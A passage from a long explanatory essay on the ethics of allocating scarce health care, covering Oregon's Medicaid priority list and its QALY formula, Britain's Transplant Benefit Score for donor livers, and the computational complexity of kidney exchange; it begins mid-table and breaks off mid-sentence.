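| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 34.1 | $118 |
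| Appendectomy | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 46.6 | $123 |

An appendectomy does about 146 times as much good as a tooth cap and costs about 151 times as much, so the two end up with nearly the same score. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb and can kill the mother, also scores nearly the same. The Commission, which worked with unrounded gains, ranked the three treatments 371st, 372nd and 377th.

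### The first list, quickly dumped

Oregonians learned of the list from newspapers in May 1990. According to Perry and Hotze, it ranked about 2,000 procedures, and most people took it to mean rationing. The ranking of tooth caps next to appendectomies became the standard example of what was wrong with it. The Commission never sent it to the legislature, and one later writer called it "the first list, quickly dumped".

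Perry and Hotze say that Oregon might have covered tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis. For that to happen, legislators would have had to draw the funding line within the six places separating the two treatments. A budget that extended past the top fifth of the list would have paid for both. The ranking still alarmed people because it implied that the two treatments were about equally good uses of money.

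The Commission's members, both doctors and lay people, also rejected the order. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked for the state on the plan, say that cheap and effective treatments for minor conditions, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, had ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. They conclude that the formula can measure the cost of remedying a condition but not how important it is to treat. That is not quite right, since the formula counts the gain in quality of life, which partly reflects importance. But it also lets a low enough cost make up for a tiny gain, and the members would not accept that.

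For its next list, in 1991, the Commission began by ranking 17 categories of care. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and bring full recovery came first, maternity care came second, and treatments that do little or nothing for the patient came last. Members then ordered the treatments within each category by benefit and cost. Finally, they moved individual treatments "by hand" wherever the order looked wrong. They moved more than 70 per cent of the lines on the list this way, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). The final order depended more on what Ross called a considered opinion than on any formula.

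### Hadorn, Eddy and the quality of the data

Hadorn thought the first list would have failed even with accurate figures, because cost-effectiveness analysis conflicts with the rule of rescue, people's strong sense that they must save a life in danger if they can, almost regardless of cost. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen had coined the phrase in 1986. Hadorn concluded that the public would never accept a ranking that ignored the rule.

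David Eddy, a physician who specialised in medical decision-making, replied in *Oregon's Methods* (1991) that the Commission had not given cost-effectiveness a fair trial. He said that the data on costs and benefits were poor, and that people misread the list by comparing one tooth cap with one appendectomy. The formula compares one appendectomy with the roughly 150 tooth caps that the same money would buy.

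The tooth cap's rank depends heavily on its low cost and the small health gain assigned to it. If a cap cost $381 instead of $38.10, its score would rise to about $1,190 per QALY and it would fall far below appendectomy. The same would happen if the gain were 0.008 instead of 0.08, and there is some reason to think that people overstate small losses of health. *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) cites a survey that asked people to rate living with a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurts mildly once a month. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 100 is perfect health, the average rating was 92. That is a loss of 0.08, the same as the gain from a tooth cap. Taken literally, this rating implies that 13 people living with one such cyst each is worse than one death.

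The Californian weights have similar oddities. Wearing glasses takes 0.101 off a person's score, while spending most of the day in a bed or chair takes off only 0.077. Someone confined to bed would usually lose points for other reasons too, so the scale does not rate wearing glasses as worse overall. But the weights are too imprecise for a formula that multiplies them by years and divides the cost by the result.

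Tammy Tengs and colleagues tested Eddy's complaint in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (1996) by comparing the 1990 list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness for the same services. They found no relation between a service's rank on the list and its estimated cost-effectiveness.

This strongly supports Eddy's first point, but researchers had published estimates for only some of the services, and their methods differed, so part of the mismatch may come from problems with the published figures. The comparison also doesn't show how people would have received a list built on good data. Still, nobody can use the 1990 ranking as an example of what the theory recommends. The misplaced tooth caps count against the way the ranking was carried out, so to make a case against the theory, Hadorn has to argue that people would object even to an accurate list.

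Baron and Ubel had 70 people on the internet rate 16 treatments with the cost of each in view, then showed them a priority list built from their own ratings and asked what they would move. Any mistakes in the ratings were therefore the participants' own. People tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up, although they had already taken cost into account. Baron and Ubel attribute this to the prominence effect, in which someone choosing between options attends mainly to the feature that seems most important. In a second experiment, participants wanted fewer changes after first having to say whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death.

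Bias therefore accounts for part of the wish to revise the list, but perhaps only a small part. The average correlation between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up was only 0.11, and 23 of the 70 participants moved nothing. A conflict between two judgements also doesn't show which one is mistaken. People who consider cost when rating treatments but forget it when reviewing the list may be careless the second time, or they may have seen from the list that their ratings produced a result they could not accept.

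### One life against 150 teeth

Eddy's second point leaves open whether many small benefits to different people can be added up to outweigh one large benefit, which is the question of aggregation. On the draft figures, 150 tooth caps yield 48 QALYs and one appendectomy yields 46.6, so the caps provide slightly more benefit. Anyone who thinks that no number of capped teeth could justify letting a person die will reject putting the caps first, even with the right comparison and perfect data.

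The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued against unlimited aggregation in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks, and the station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's. Likewise, no one with a bad tooth has as serious a complaint as the patient with appendicitis.

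Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian, defended aggregation in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Most people agree that it is worse for many people to lose a limb than for one person to die. It also seems worse for a still larger number to suffer a slightly smaller injury than for the first group to lose a limb. If each step down to headaches holds, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, enough headaches are worse than a death. Norcross adds that we already accept such trades, since a much lower speed limit would save lives but most of us would rather arrive sooner.

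Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) defends a position in between, on which smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if each is serious enough in comparison with it. Many lost hands can outweigh a life, for example, but no number of bad teeth can. This fits many people's judgements but makes it hard to rank treatments in a list. Suppose bad teeth are serious enough to count against lost hands, and lost hands against a life. When the claims are compared two at a time, enough lost hands outweigh the life, enough bad teeth outweigh the hands, and the life outweighs any number of bad teeth. Someone can still choose when all three claims are present, by setting the teeth aside, but no fixed ranking of the treatments will be right in every comparison.

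We can test whether aggregation is to blame for the ranking of tooth caps by imagining 150 people who each have a bad tooth. One of them will get appendicitis, and nobody knows who. They can buy caps for everyone or an appendectomy for whoever needs it. On the draft figures, each person should slightly prefer the cap, which gains them 0.32 QALYs, to appendectomy cover, which gains them an expected 0.31. Few people would choose the cap over protection against a 1 in 150 chance of dying young. Each person is comparing only their own benefits, so a moral objection to adding up different people's benefits cannot explain that choice. More likely, the draft overstated the gain from the cap, or people care more about avoiding an early death than QALYs reflect, and a utilitarian can accept either explanation.

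One proposed repair builds such preferences into the weights. Respondents say how many people they would have to cure of a condition to do as much good as saving a given number of lives, instead of rating the condition directly. Baron and Ubel give the example of someone who rates a condition halfway between death and health but would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. The second answer implies that the condition is at most a quarter as bad as death. The repair fails for a respondent who says that no number of tooth caps is worth a life. A cap then has a value of zero, and Oregon would never pay for one, even if the only alternative were a slightly less useful dental treatment. This problem is in the theory, because no single weight for the tooth can express that respondent's view.

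### Rescue as a principle and as a bias

The rule of rescue holds that saving a life should take priority over smaller benefits, and that a person we can see and name has a stronger claim than someone we know only as a statistic. Both ideas favored Coby Howard. The tooth-cap dispute involves only the first, since nobody on the Commission knew who would get appendicitis.

Priority for the seriously ill is a respectable moral principle, and a formula can include it by giving extra weight to their gains. It is harder to defend favouring patients because the public can see them. A woman who would die next year for lack of prenatal care is as real as Coby Howard was, but no reporter can name her yet. Kitzhaber argued for basic care on the grounds that such people had been overlooked. Defenders of the rule reply that a community loses something valuable if it can watch a child die for want of money,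 and that this loss counts too. They may be right, but the loss would be one consideration among several, and counting it would favour the families who reached the newspapers first.

### The disability objection

Oregon needed a federal waiver to depart from the normal Medicaid rules. Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused it on 3 August 1992. His department found considerable evidence that the Commission had treated disabled people's lives as worth less than other people's, which conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Terdal (2024) reprints the decision in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

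The Commission had already abandoned the cost-per-QALY formula, but it still used the telephone survey to order treatments within the categories. The department objected that people without disabilities systematically underrate life with a disability. The Commission had noted in its own report that people who had experienced a health problem considered it less severe than other people did. Oregon's lawyers said the survey had a limited effect, but the department cited the state's own analysis, in which replacing the survey values with a constant 0.5 moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places and one by 161.

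The department also objected to how the list ranked transplants for alcoholics. The list placed liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis at line 690, too low for coverage, and transplants for other cirrhosis at line 366. The department saw no medical reason for the difference. It suggested that Oregon could instead require evidence that a patient had enough support to stay in rehabilitation.

Better survey answers would not remove the difficulty with QALYs, because the same weight determines both the value of saving a disabled person's life and the value of treating the disability. Suppose two people each need an operation to live another ten years, and one of them uses a wheelchair and is given a quality-of-life weight of 0.6. Saving that person yields six QALYs, and saving the other yields ten. If wheelchair users themselves put the weight at 0.9, saving the first person yields nine. But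 then ten years' relief from the disability is worth only one QALY instead of four, so treatments for it rank lower. Many disabled people hold that their lives are worth as much as anyone's and that treatment for their condition matters a great deal, and no single weight can reflect both beliefs. A planner could count every year of life saved as a full year and use the weights only for treatments that improve health. That avoids the insult to disabled people, but the planner is then no longer maximising QALYs, because a principle of equal treatment limits the calculation.

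DiPrete and Coffman say that the Commission reluctantly removed the survey data. As they remember it, federal officials would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The published decision was less strict. It allowed any neutral factor that did not take disability into account or have a particular exclusionary effect on disabled people. With most measures of health outcomes gone, the members' judgement determined more of the ranking. The public's values still affected the result, but only through what members remembered of the hearings and meetings, and nobody could check those memories for the same bias.

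### Back to a formula

Oregon began using the list in February 1994, with money for 565 of its 696 lines. It saved less than its designers had hoped. DiPrete and Coffman report that the covered treatments cost about 90 per cent as much as the whole list would have, because much of the most expensive care ranked high. When revenue fell, the federal government was reluctant to let Oregon cut more benefits, so the state tightened eligibility and payments, which it had promised not to do. In 2003 it raised premiums for people who had gained cover under the expansion. Perry and Hotze say that enrolment in that group dropped from 104,000 in 2002 to 49,000, which few policymakers had foreseen.

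In 2006 the Commission replaced the 17 categories with nine and returned to a formula. Each category has a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care. Members score each condition for its effect on healthy life, suffering, other people and vulnerable groups, and in some categories for the complications that early treatment prevents. They add these scores and multiply the sum by the category weight, the treatment's effectiveness and the share of patients who need it.

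The Oregon Health Authority gives two examples of its scoring formula. Schizophrenia scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, and a mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2. Cost affects the ranking only when scores are tied. Members of the body that chose the weights had to move fewer than 5 per cent of the lines by hand. This is weak evidence for the formula, because the same body judged the results.

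The new order is a problem for Hadorn's argument. In 1991 the Commission ranked treatment for acute fatal conditions first. Now treatment for fatal conditions, including appendectomy, came sixth of the nine categories with a weight of 40, behind contraception at 70. If the rule of rescue always defeated a ranking, this one should have failed too. But DiPrete and Coffman expected the set of uncovered treatments to stay virtually the same, and appendectomies remained covered. People may tolerate a low rank for life-saving care as long as nobody goes without it.

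### The list at the end of 2026

Oregon is the only state with such a list, and the legislature has not moved the funding line since 2012, as the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* notes. In 2026 the state funds the first 470 of the list's 641 lines. The funding line loses its legal force on 1 January 2027, a condition the federal government set when it renewed the waiver in 2022. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List of Health Services Moves from Waiver to State Plan Authority* (2022) presented the change as a sign that the process no longer needed testing, and said the process would still guide coverage. But by early 2026 the Oregon Health Authority (2026) was telling legislators that the state could no longer refuse a treatment because of its rank.

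A bill to remove the list from state law died in February 2026 after Kitzhaber and the organisations that run Medicaid plans opposed it (Willamette Week, *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan “Is Dead,” Sponsor Says*, 2026). The list remains in statute, but the agency said it would change the list's structure by administrative rule to comply with federal law. Under the draft plan in Wilson's *Notice of Intent* (2026), officials will ask from January whether a treatment is medically necessary and belongs to a category of care that Oregon covers, using the list as a guide to medical necessity. Treatments for tension headaches and fibromyalgia will gain coverage. The state estimates that the additional services will raise its payments to health plans by 0.7 per cent, so the line was saving very little on treatments that patients needed.

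The budget problem that led to the list has returned. In *Oregon is hundreds of millions short in Medicaid funding*, Templeton (2026) reported in late October that neither leading candidate for governor had shared a plan for closing the gap. From January, the winner will not be able to close it by moving the list's coverage line.

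## Britain's liver allocation score: one objective and a shared queue

Oregon could have covered more treatments with more money, but money does much less to relieve a shortage of donor livers. The rules for allocating them affect who survives. On 1 April 2023 there were 815 people on the UK waiting list for a liver, and another 1,148 joined over the next twelve months. Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that 884 of these 1,963 people, or 45 per cent, had a transplant in that time.

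Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has ranked most adults on the liver waiting list by a single number, the extra time a patient can expect to live with the liver on offer compared with having no transplant. The British formula has been in use for more than eight years, while Oregon's commission gave up its formula within about a year.

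### From donor zones to a national ranking

Some donors are brain-dead but on a ventilator, so blood keeps reaching the liver until surgeons remove it. Others die when their heart stops, and their livers go without oxygen for a time. The 2018 reform changed the rules only for livers from brain-dead donors.

Under the old rules, these livers went first to "super-urgent" patients anywhere in the country, meaning those who would soon die without a transplant, and then to a few small groups. If none of these patients could use a liver, it went to the transplant centre in whose zone the donor had died, and the doctors there chose one of their own patients, usually by estimated need. If they declined it, it was offered to other centres. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on which donors died in their centre's zone.

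The super-urgent patients and the small groups still come first. After them, the liver is now offered to a named patient anywhere in the UK, whose doctors can still turn it down. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the score is different for each liver because it depends on both the donor and the patient.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) traces the rule to a working group formed in November 2013. The group had to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

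Benefit is one of three measures that doctors use to rank patients, and Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, define them as follows:

- Urgency: how soon the patient will die without a transplant.
- Utility: how long the patient will live with one.
- Benefit: the difference between survival with a transplant and survival without one.

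Someone who rejects all three can hold that every patient deserves a fair chance, and give the liver to whoever has waited longest or draw lots.

### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Statisticians built two models from the records of past patients. One estimates a patient's chance of being alive on each future day without a transplant, and the other estimates that chance if the patient receives the liver on offer. Each model starts from a standard survival curve and adjusts it for the patient's characteristics.

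Adding up the chances of being alive on each day gives the number of days a patient can expect to live. The score does this for the next five years, or about 1,826 days:

score = (expected days alive with this liver) − (expected days alive without a transplant)

A patient who can expect 1,600 of those days with the liver and 600 without it scores 1,000. The computer calculates this score for every eligible patient whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

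The models use 16 facts about the patient. Twelve are age, type of liver disease, year of joining the list, five blood tests, kidney support, fluid in the abdomen, earlier abdominal surgery and whether the patient is in hospital. The other four, which apply only to patients with liver cancer, are hepatitis C, a tumour marker in the blood, and the size and number of tumours. The models also use six facts about the donor, including age, cause of death and diabetes.

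None of these facts records how the patient feels, so a year of constant pain counts the same as a year of good health. The score therefore avoids the objection that defeated Oregon's first waiver request, that disabled people's years count for less. But a transplant that makes a miserable life bearable without lengthening it scores zero.

### Five years or a lifetime

The score ignores everything after the fifth year. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups say that the designers had too little long-term data to look further ahead, and that the limit makes the score underestimate the benefit to younger people. An example with two invented patients shows how much the limit can matter. All figures are in years.

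| | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| **Gain over five years** | **0.8** | **2.4** |
| Whole remaining life, without a transplant | 8 | 2.5 |
| Whole remaining life, with a transplant | 38 | 14 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **30** | **11.5** |

Over five years, the 60-year-old gains three times as much life as the 30-year-old and gets the liver. Over a lifetime, the 30-year-old gains more than twice as much as the 60-year-old. Both calculations use the same medical facts and aim to maximise years of life, and they differ only in the time horizon.

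A five-year limit counts the first five years fully and later years not at all. If each later year counted for a tenth of an earlier one, the 30-year-old would gain about 3.7 weighted years (0.8 + 2.92) and the 60-year-old about 3.3 (2.4 + 0.91). The 30-year-old moves ahead once a later year counts for more than about 8 per cent of an earlier one. Better records would improve estimates of how many later years each patient will have, but they could not settle how much those years should matter. Poor data hardly justify ignoring distant years altogether, though they are a reason to give them less weight.

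The designers have a better defence, which is that the lifetime figures compare a transplant now with never having one. The 30-year-old will probably still be alive when the next suitable liver arrives, but the 60-year-old may not be. Using a short horizon roughly identifies who can safely wait. This defence works only if younger patients get a liver before they become desperately ill.

The other principles also give different answers for this pair. Urgency favours the 60-year-old, who will die sooner without a transplant. Utility favours the 30-year-old, who will live longer with one. Benefit over five years also favours the 60-year-old, and it will often give the same answer as urgency, because most recipients survive for most of the five years. Their results after transplant therefore differ little, and they differ mainly in how they would do without one.

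### Results since 2018

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the designers tested the score before using it. The designers simulated who would have received each liver under three rules, using records of patients that had not been used to build the models. One rule ranked patients by survival on the waiting list, one by survival after transplant, and one by the difference between the two. The designers compared deaths on the list and years of life under each rule, and chose the third rule.

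In the scheme's first two years, 68 per cent of livers from brain-dead donors were offered by score. Deaths on the waiting list fell compared with the period before (p < 0.0001), and patients lived longer from the day they joined the list (p = 0.005). Survival after transplant did not worsen. These results favour the scheme, but other changes in care between the two periods may explain part of the improvement.

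Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, compares patients by the year they joined the waiting list. Before the reform, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, so it is hard to tell how much of the early gain has lasted. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly.

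The reform also moved livers from younger patients to older ones, and death rates became more equal across ages. The scheme became fairer if fairness means that all patients on the list should face a similar risk of dying, but it left younger patients worse off.

Records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, combined with synthetic data, show that the shift comes mainly from predicted survival without a transplant. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had the same median severity of liver disease, 56 on the UK's standard scale. Yet the score's first model predicted that the older group would survive a median of 263 days without a transplant and the younger group 861. The second model predicted almost the same median survival with a transplant, 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. The older group's median score was 1,317, compared with 706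 for the younger group.

Nearly all of that gap comes from the predictions for patients without a transplant. If older patients die about three times as fast as younger ones at the same severity, sending them the livers prevents deaths. But waiting-list records are weak evidence for that difference. Patients who get a transplant drop out of the records of people who went without, and doctors used to choose patients largely by need. If they gave livers to deteriorating younger patients more often than to deteriorating older ones, the records would understate younger patients' risk of dying on the list.

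The scheme also had an unintended effect on patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. The seven patient groups say officials adjusted the algorithm after monitoring revealed the problem, and in 2025 the groups asked whether the adjustment had worked. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) cites independent simulations suggesting that the score may be too simple to predict these patients' benefit accurately.

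Cancer patients are hard to score because their tumour can become too advanced for a transplant while their liver still works fairly well. Their share of new adult registrations, excluding super-urgent patients, fell from 20 per cent in the year before the reform to 17 per cent in 2024/25. The score may not have caused this fall, since Hann and Neuberger (2023) note in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* that better treatments have made liver cancer a less common reason for a transplant.

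### How one offer changes the queue

When a liver goes to one patient, the others on the list wait longer, and some become sicker. That may raise their scores, but it may also make them too ill for surgery. Meanwhile, new patients join the list. Every offer therefore affects the risk and rank of everyone still waiting.

Giving each liver to the patient with the highest score doesn't always save the most years of life. Suppose one liver arrives today and another in six months, and only two patients need them. Elif, who has cirrhosis, would gain 3.0 years from a transplant today or 2.8 from one in six months, allowing for the chance that she dies first. Tom, who has cancer, would gain 2.5 years today, but in six months his tumour will be too advanced for a transplant. Elif has the higher score, so she gets today's liver, Tom gets nothing, and the total gain is 3.0 years. If Tom got today's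 liver and Elif got the next one, the total would be 5.3 years.

The town council made the same kind of mistake when it scored the coal plant and the bus line separately. Here too, the remedy is to keep the aim and score whole sequences of offers. This is harder with livers, since nobody knows when the next one will arrive or who will have joined the list by then. The designers' simulations partly addressed this by comparing the rules' effects on the whole list. But the designers tested only three rules, and one that accounted for how little time some patients had left might have done better.

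NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) reminds centres to keep sending new data on their patients so that the computer can calculate up-to-date scores. If a hospital in Leeds is late in reporting that a patient has worsened, a liver may go to someone in London with less to gain.

National matching also has effects outside the queue, because livers travel further. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Flight Costs* (2025) responds to concern about the growing number of flights. Livers were also more likely to go unused after the reform, but something other than the score was probably responsible for much of the increase. Mehew and colleagues found that the odds of a liver going unused rose by 24 per cent for brain-dead donors and by 27 per cent for donors whose hearts had stopped, even though the rules for the second group's livers had not changed.

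### Patients outside the score

Several groups have priority over everyone with a score. Super-urgent patients come first, in order of how long they have been registered. Children with hepatoblastoma (a rare liver cancer) and some other very sick patients come next, followed by people who need a liver along with a bowel, heart or lungs. If a liver is suitable for splitting, the smaller part is offered to children and small adults before the rest is offered to adults with scores.

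Patients with "variant syndromes" are on a separate list. Their disease may cause great suffering without showing up in the usual measures of severity. One patient quoted by the seven patient groups could hardly sleep or work because of constant itching. For each liver that reaches this stage, the computer picks between the two lists at random, with a 90 per cent chance of choosing the scored patients and a 10 per cent chance of choosing those with variant syndromes, matching each group's share of registrations. On the variant list, the patient who has waited longest comes first. A scheme best known for maximising benefit therefore also includes a fair-chances rule.

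The score also excludes livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. These livers are roughly twice as likely to fail, and centres still choose who receives them. According to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*, these donors gave 727 livers in the year to March 2025, but surgeons transplanted only 309. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, has provisionally recommended a way of supplying these livers with oxygenated blood before removal. If more become usable, centres will control a larger share of transplants unless the rules change.

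The score allocates fewer livers than its fame suggests. UK centres carried out 6,623 liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. About 2,389 livers, a little over a third as many, went to patients who were offered them by score, though that count leaves out some months of the pandemic. Surgeons also turn down many offers. Half of the patients who had any named offer had two or fewer, but one had 34.

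The score doesn't decide who joins the list either. Hann and Neuberger describe a rule of thumb from 1999 that a patient should have a better than even chance of being alive five years after the transplant, with an acceptable quality of life. They call it arbitrary but useful. Doctors therefore refuse some people who would benefit from a transplant, but not enough to meet this standard.

### What the public will accept

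In 2023, Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues reported an online survey of 172 people in the UK about using artificial intelligence to allocate livers. About 69 per cent found it at least slightly acceptable, and 73 per cent disagreed that it would make them less likely to donate their organs. Most expected it to be more consistent (89 per cent) and less biased (82 per cent) than people. But 73 per cent thought it would be worse at considering the details of individual cases, and 62 per cent thought it would dehumanise healthcare.

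Survey respondents cared more about accuracy, consistency and impartiality than about whether anyone could interpret the decision. Patient groups put more emphasis on openness. They want experts to review the calculation and publish it in a form that patients can understand. The survey was small and asked about AI in general, so it supports the present score only indirectly.

Most respondents also wanted urgency, life years gained, age and quality of life to count. A score with a single objective cannot count all of these. Some of their other answers raise a difficulty for ranking by benefit. Two patients might both be twice as likely as average to reject a new liver in the first year, one because of an overactive immune system and the other because they will probably not take the necessary drugs. A score that counts only survival has to treat them alike. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues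 (2025) conclude that it should, because they find no ethically relevant difference between the two predictions.

The public was less sure. About 92 per cent accepted giving a patient lower priority for a reason like the first, but only 70 per cent accepted it for a reason like the second. The main objection is that the patient loses a chance of life because of something that has not happened and may never happen. The paper's reply is that ignoring the prediction also harms the patient who would have gained more from the liver.

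### The 2025 review

The designers expected to have to revise the scheme. Before the launch, NHS Blood and Transplant (2017) planned regular monitoring to "correct unintended consequences". By 2025 a full review was under way, and the seven patient groups asked for it to reconsider the role of age and include quality of life. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. But some patients said they were existing rather than living, and a few had thought of suicide. One had waited more than three years, was 39 by the time of the transplant, and had to restart a career from nothing.

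A defender of the score can reply that some patients are not there to testify. If a liver goes to someone in great distress who would have survived the year without it, another person may die waiting. The score avoids having to decide how many months of misery justify a given risk of death only because it gives misery no weight. Oregon tried to settle that kind of question by telephone survey.

PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response, describes the review's draft recommendations. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease usually diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. The draft proposed a need-based score that would include quality of life and no longer use age as an unadjusted factor. Patients with certain diagnoses would get extra "exception points". Patients could appeal, and anyone could use a calculator to work out a score.

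Ranking patients by need instead of benefit would not by itself help younger patients, since the 60-year-old in the invented pair has the more urgent need. Removing age from the score might help them. In the Edinburgh records the two age groups were equally ill on the standard scale, so a score based on severity alone would have ranked them about equally. But if age does make waiting more dangerous, more older patients would die.

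Exception points bring back the trade-offs that a single objective was meant to avoid, because a committee has to decide how many points an unbearable itch is worth. PSC Support agreed with the reviewers that no validated tool yet measures these patients' quality of life, but it thought developing one was essential. It also wanted centres, until a new system had proved fair, to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Doctors had been using those livers to help patients who ranked low on the score, and allocating every liver by the national score would remove that local remedy for its faults.

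Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of that year that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. In July 2026, Mehew and colleagues still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the current rule. The review has changed the plans for the scheme but does not yet seem to have changed any patient's rank.

NHS Blood and Transplant has meanwhile changed its priorities for hearts. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 2 December the service promised children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Children had come behind adults in the queue whenever the donor was 16 or older, and doctors and families objected that children waited five times as long. One reason for the change is that children should have the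 same chance of a heart as adults. Another is that they have had less life than the others on the list. The first reason would justify priority only until the waits were equal, while the second would justify it even if children waited less time than adults.

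## Kidney exchange: a moral calculation that computers do well

A healthy person can give away one kidney and live with the other, so many patients with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to donate. But around 40 per cent of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025). The two may have incompatible blood groups, or the patient may have antibodies that would attack the donor's tissue.

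In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors. Suppose Amir's wife cannot give him a kidney but could give one to Beth, and Beth's brother could give one to Amir. If the two donors swap patients, both patients get a transplant. In a three-way cycle, the first patient's donor gives to the second patient, the second patient's donor gives to the third, and the third patient's donor gives to the first.

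A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who offers a kidney to a stranger without asking for one in return. The recipient's own donor then gives to another patient, and so on, until the last donor gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list.

South Korean surgeons carried out the first exchanges in 1991, and the Netherlands set up the first national programme in 2004. Britain followed in 2007, after new laws allowed unpaid transplants between strangers.

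Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Otherwise Amir's wife could back out once he had his kidney, leaving Beth with no transplant and her brother with no kidney to trade. Long cycles need many operating theatres at once, and one patient's illness can stop all the operations. Most programmes therefore limit cycles to a few pairs. Chains are safer, because each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one.

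### Four pairs, two plans

Suppose a pool has four pairs. Pair 1 can swap with pair 2, pair 2 with pair 3, and pair 3 with pair 4. No other exchange is possible. If a coordinator arranges the swap between pairs 2 and 3 first, perhaps because their tissue matches best, two patients get kidneys, but pairs 1 and 4 have nobody left to swap with. If the coordinator instead matches 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, all four patients get kidneys.

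Considered alone, the swap between pairs 2 and 3 is at least as good as either of the others, but it uses up the only partners that pairs 1 and 4 had. Yaacov took this kind of interdependence as a reason to doubt calculation from a single perspective. In kidney exchange it is a reason to calculate, because a coordinator who handles one swap at a time can lose half the possible transplants.

### From eight combinations to a billion

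The coordinator can accept or reject each of three possible swaps, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Three of these would require a donor to give two kidneys, so five remain. As with the town council's decisions, each additional choice doubles the number of combinations, so n choices give 2ⁿ.

Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, illustrates the problem in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) with a customer at a salad bar who wants the best mixture of 30 ingredients. At one salad a second, the customer would need about 34 years to imagine the billion or so possible mixtures. A computer that checked a billion mixtures a second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. Even a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

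Computational complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the size of the pool multiplies the work by eight if the work grows as n³, but if it grows as 2ⁿ, adding one choice is enough to double it.

A computer can solve kidney exchange in a practical amount of time if the programme allows only two-way swaps. Starting from the poor plan in the example, it can look for a route between two unmatched pairs that alternates between swaps outside the plan and swaps inside it, such as the route from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Dropping the middle swap and adding the outer two gives the plan one more swap. Mathematicians have proved that a plan with no such route is the largest possible, so the computer can stop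 there without listing every combination.

Allowing cycles of up to three pairs makes the problem NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes a very long time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast way to solve it would give us a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

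David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2007 that kidney exchange with three-way cycles is NP-hard. They started from an older puzzle already known to be NP-hard. In one version, a school has a list of acceptable combinations of a tutor, a pupil and a time slot, and must choose combinations that use every tutor, pupil and slot exactly once. Any such puzzle can be rewritten as a pool of patients and donors, so a fast method for kidney exchange would also solve the puzzle quickly.

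The problem would be tractable again if cycles could be any length, but programmes limit their length, largely to protect patients from broken promises and failed exchanges.

### How a computer finds the best plan

National programmes still find the best plan, usually by integer programming. In this method, a computer maximises a sum whose variables must be whole numbers, subject to certain limits. Each possible exchange has a variable that equals 1 if the exchange goes ahead and 0 if it does not. In the four-pair example, let a stand for the swap between pairs 1 and 2, b for 2 and 3, and c for 3 and 4. The computer has to

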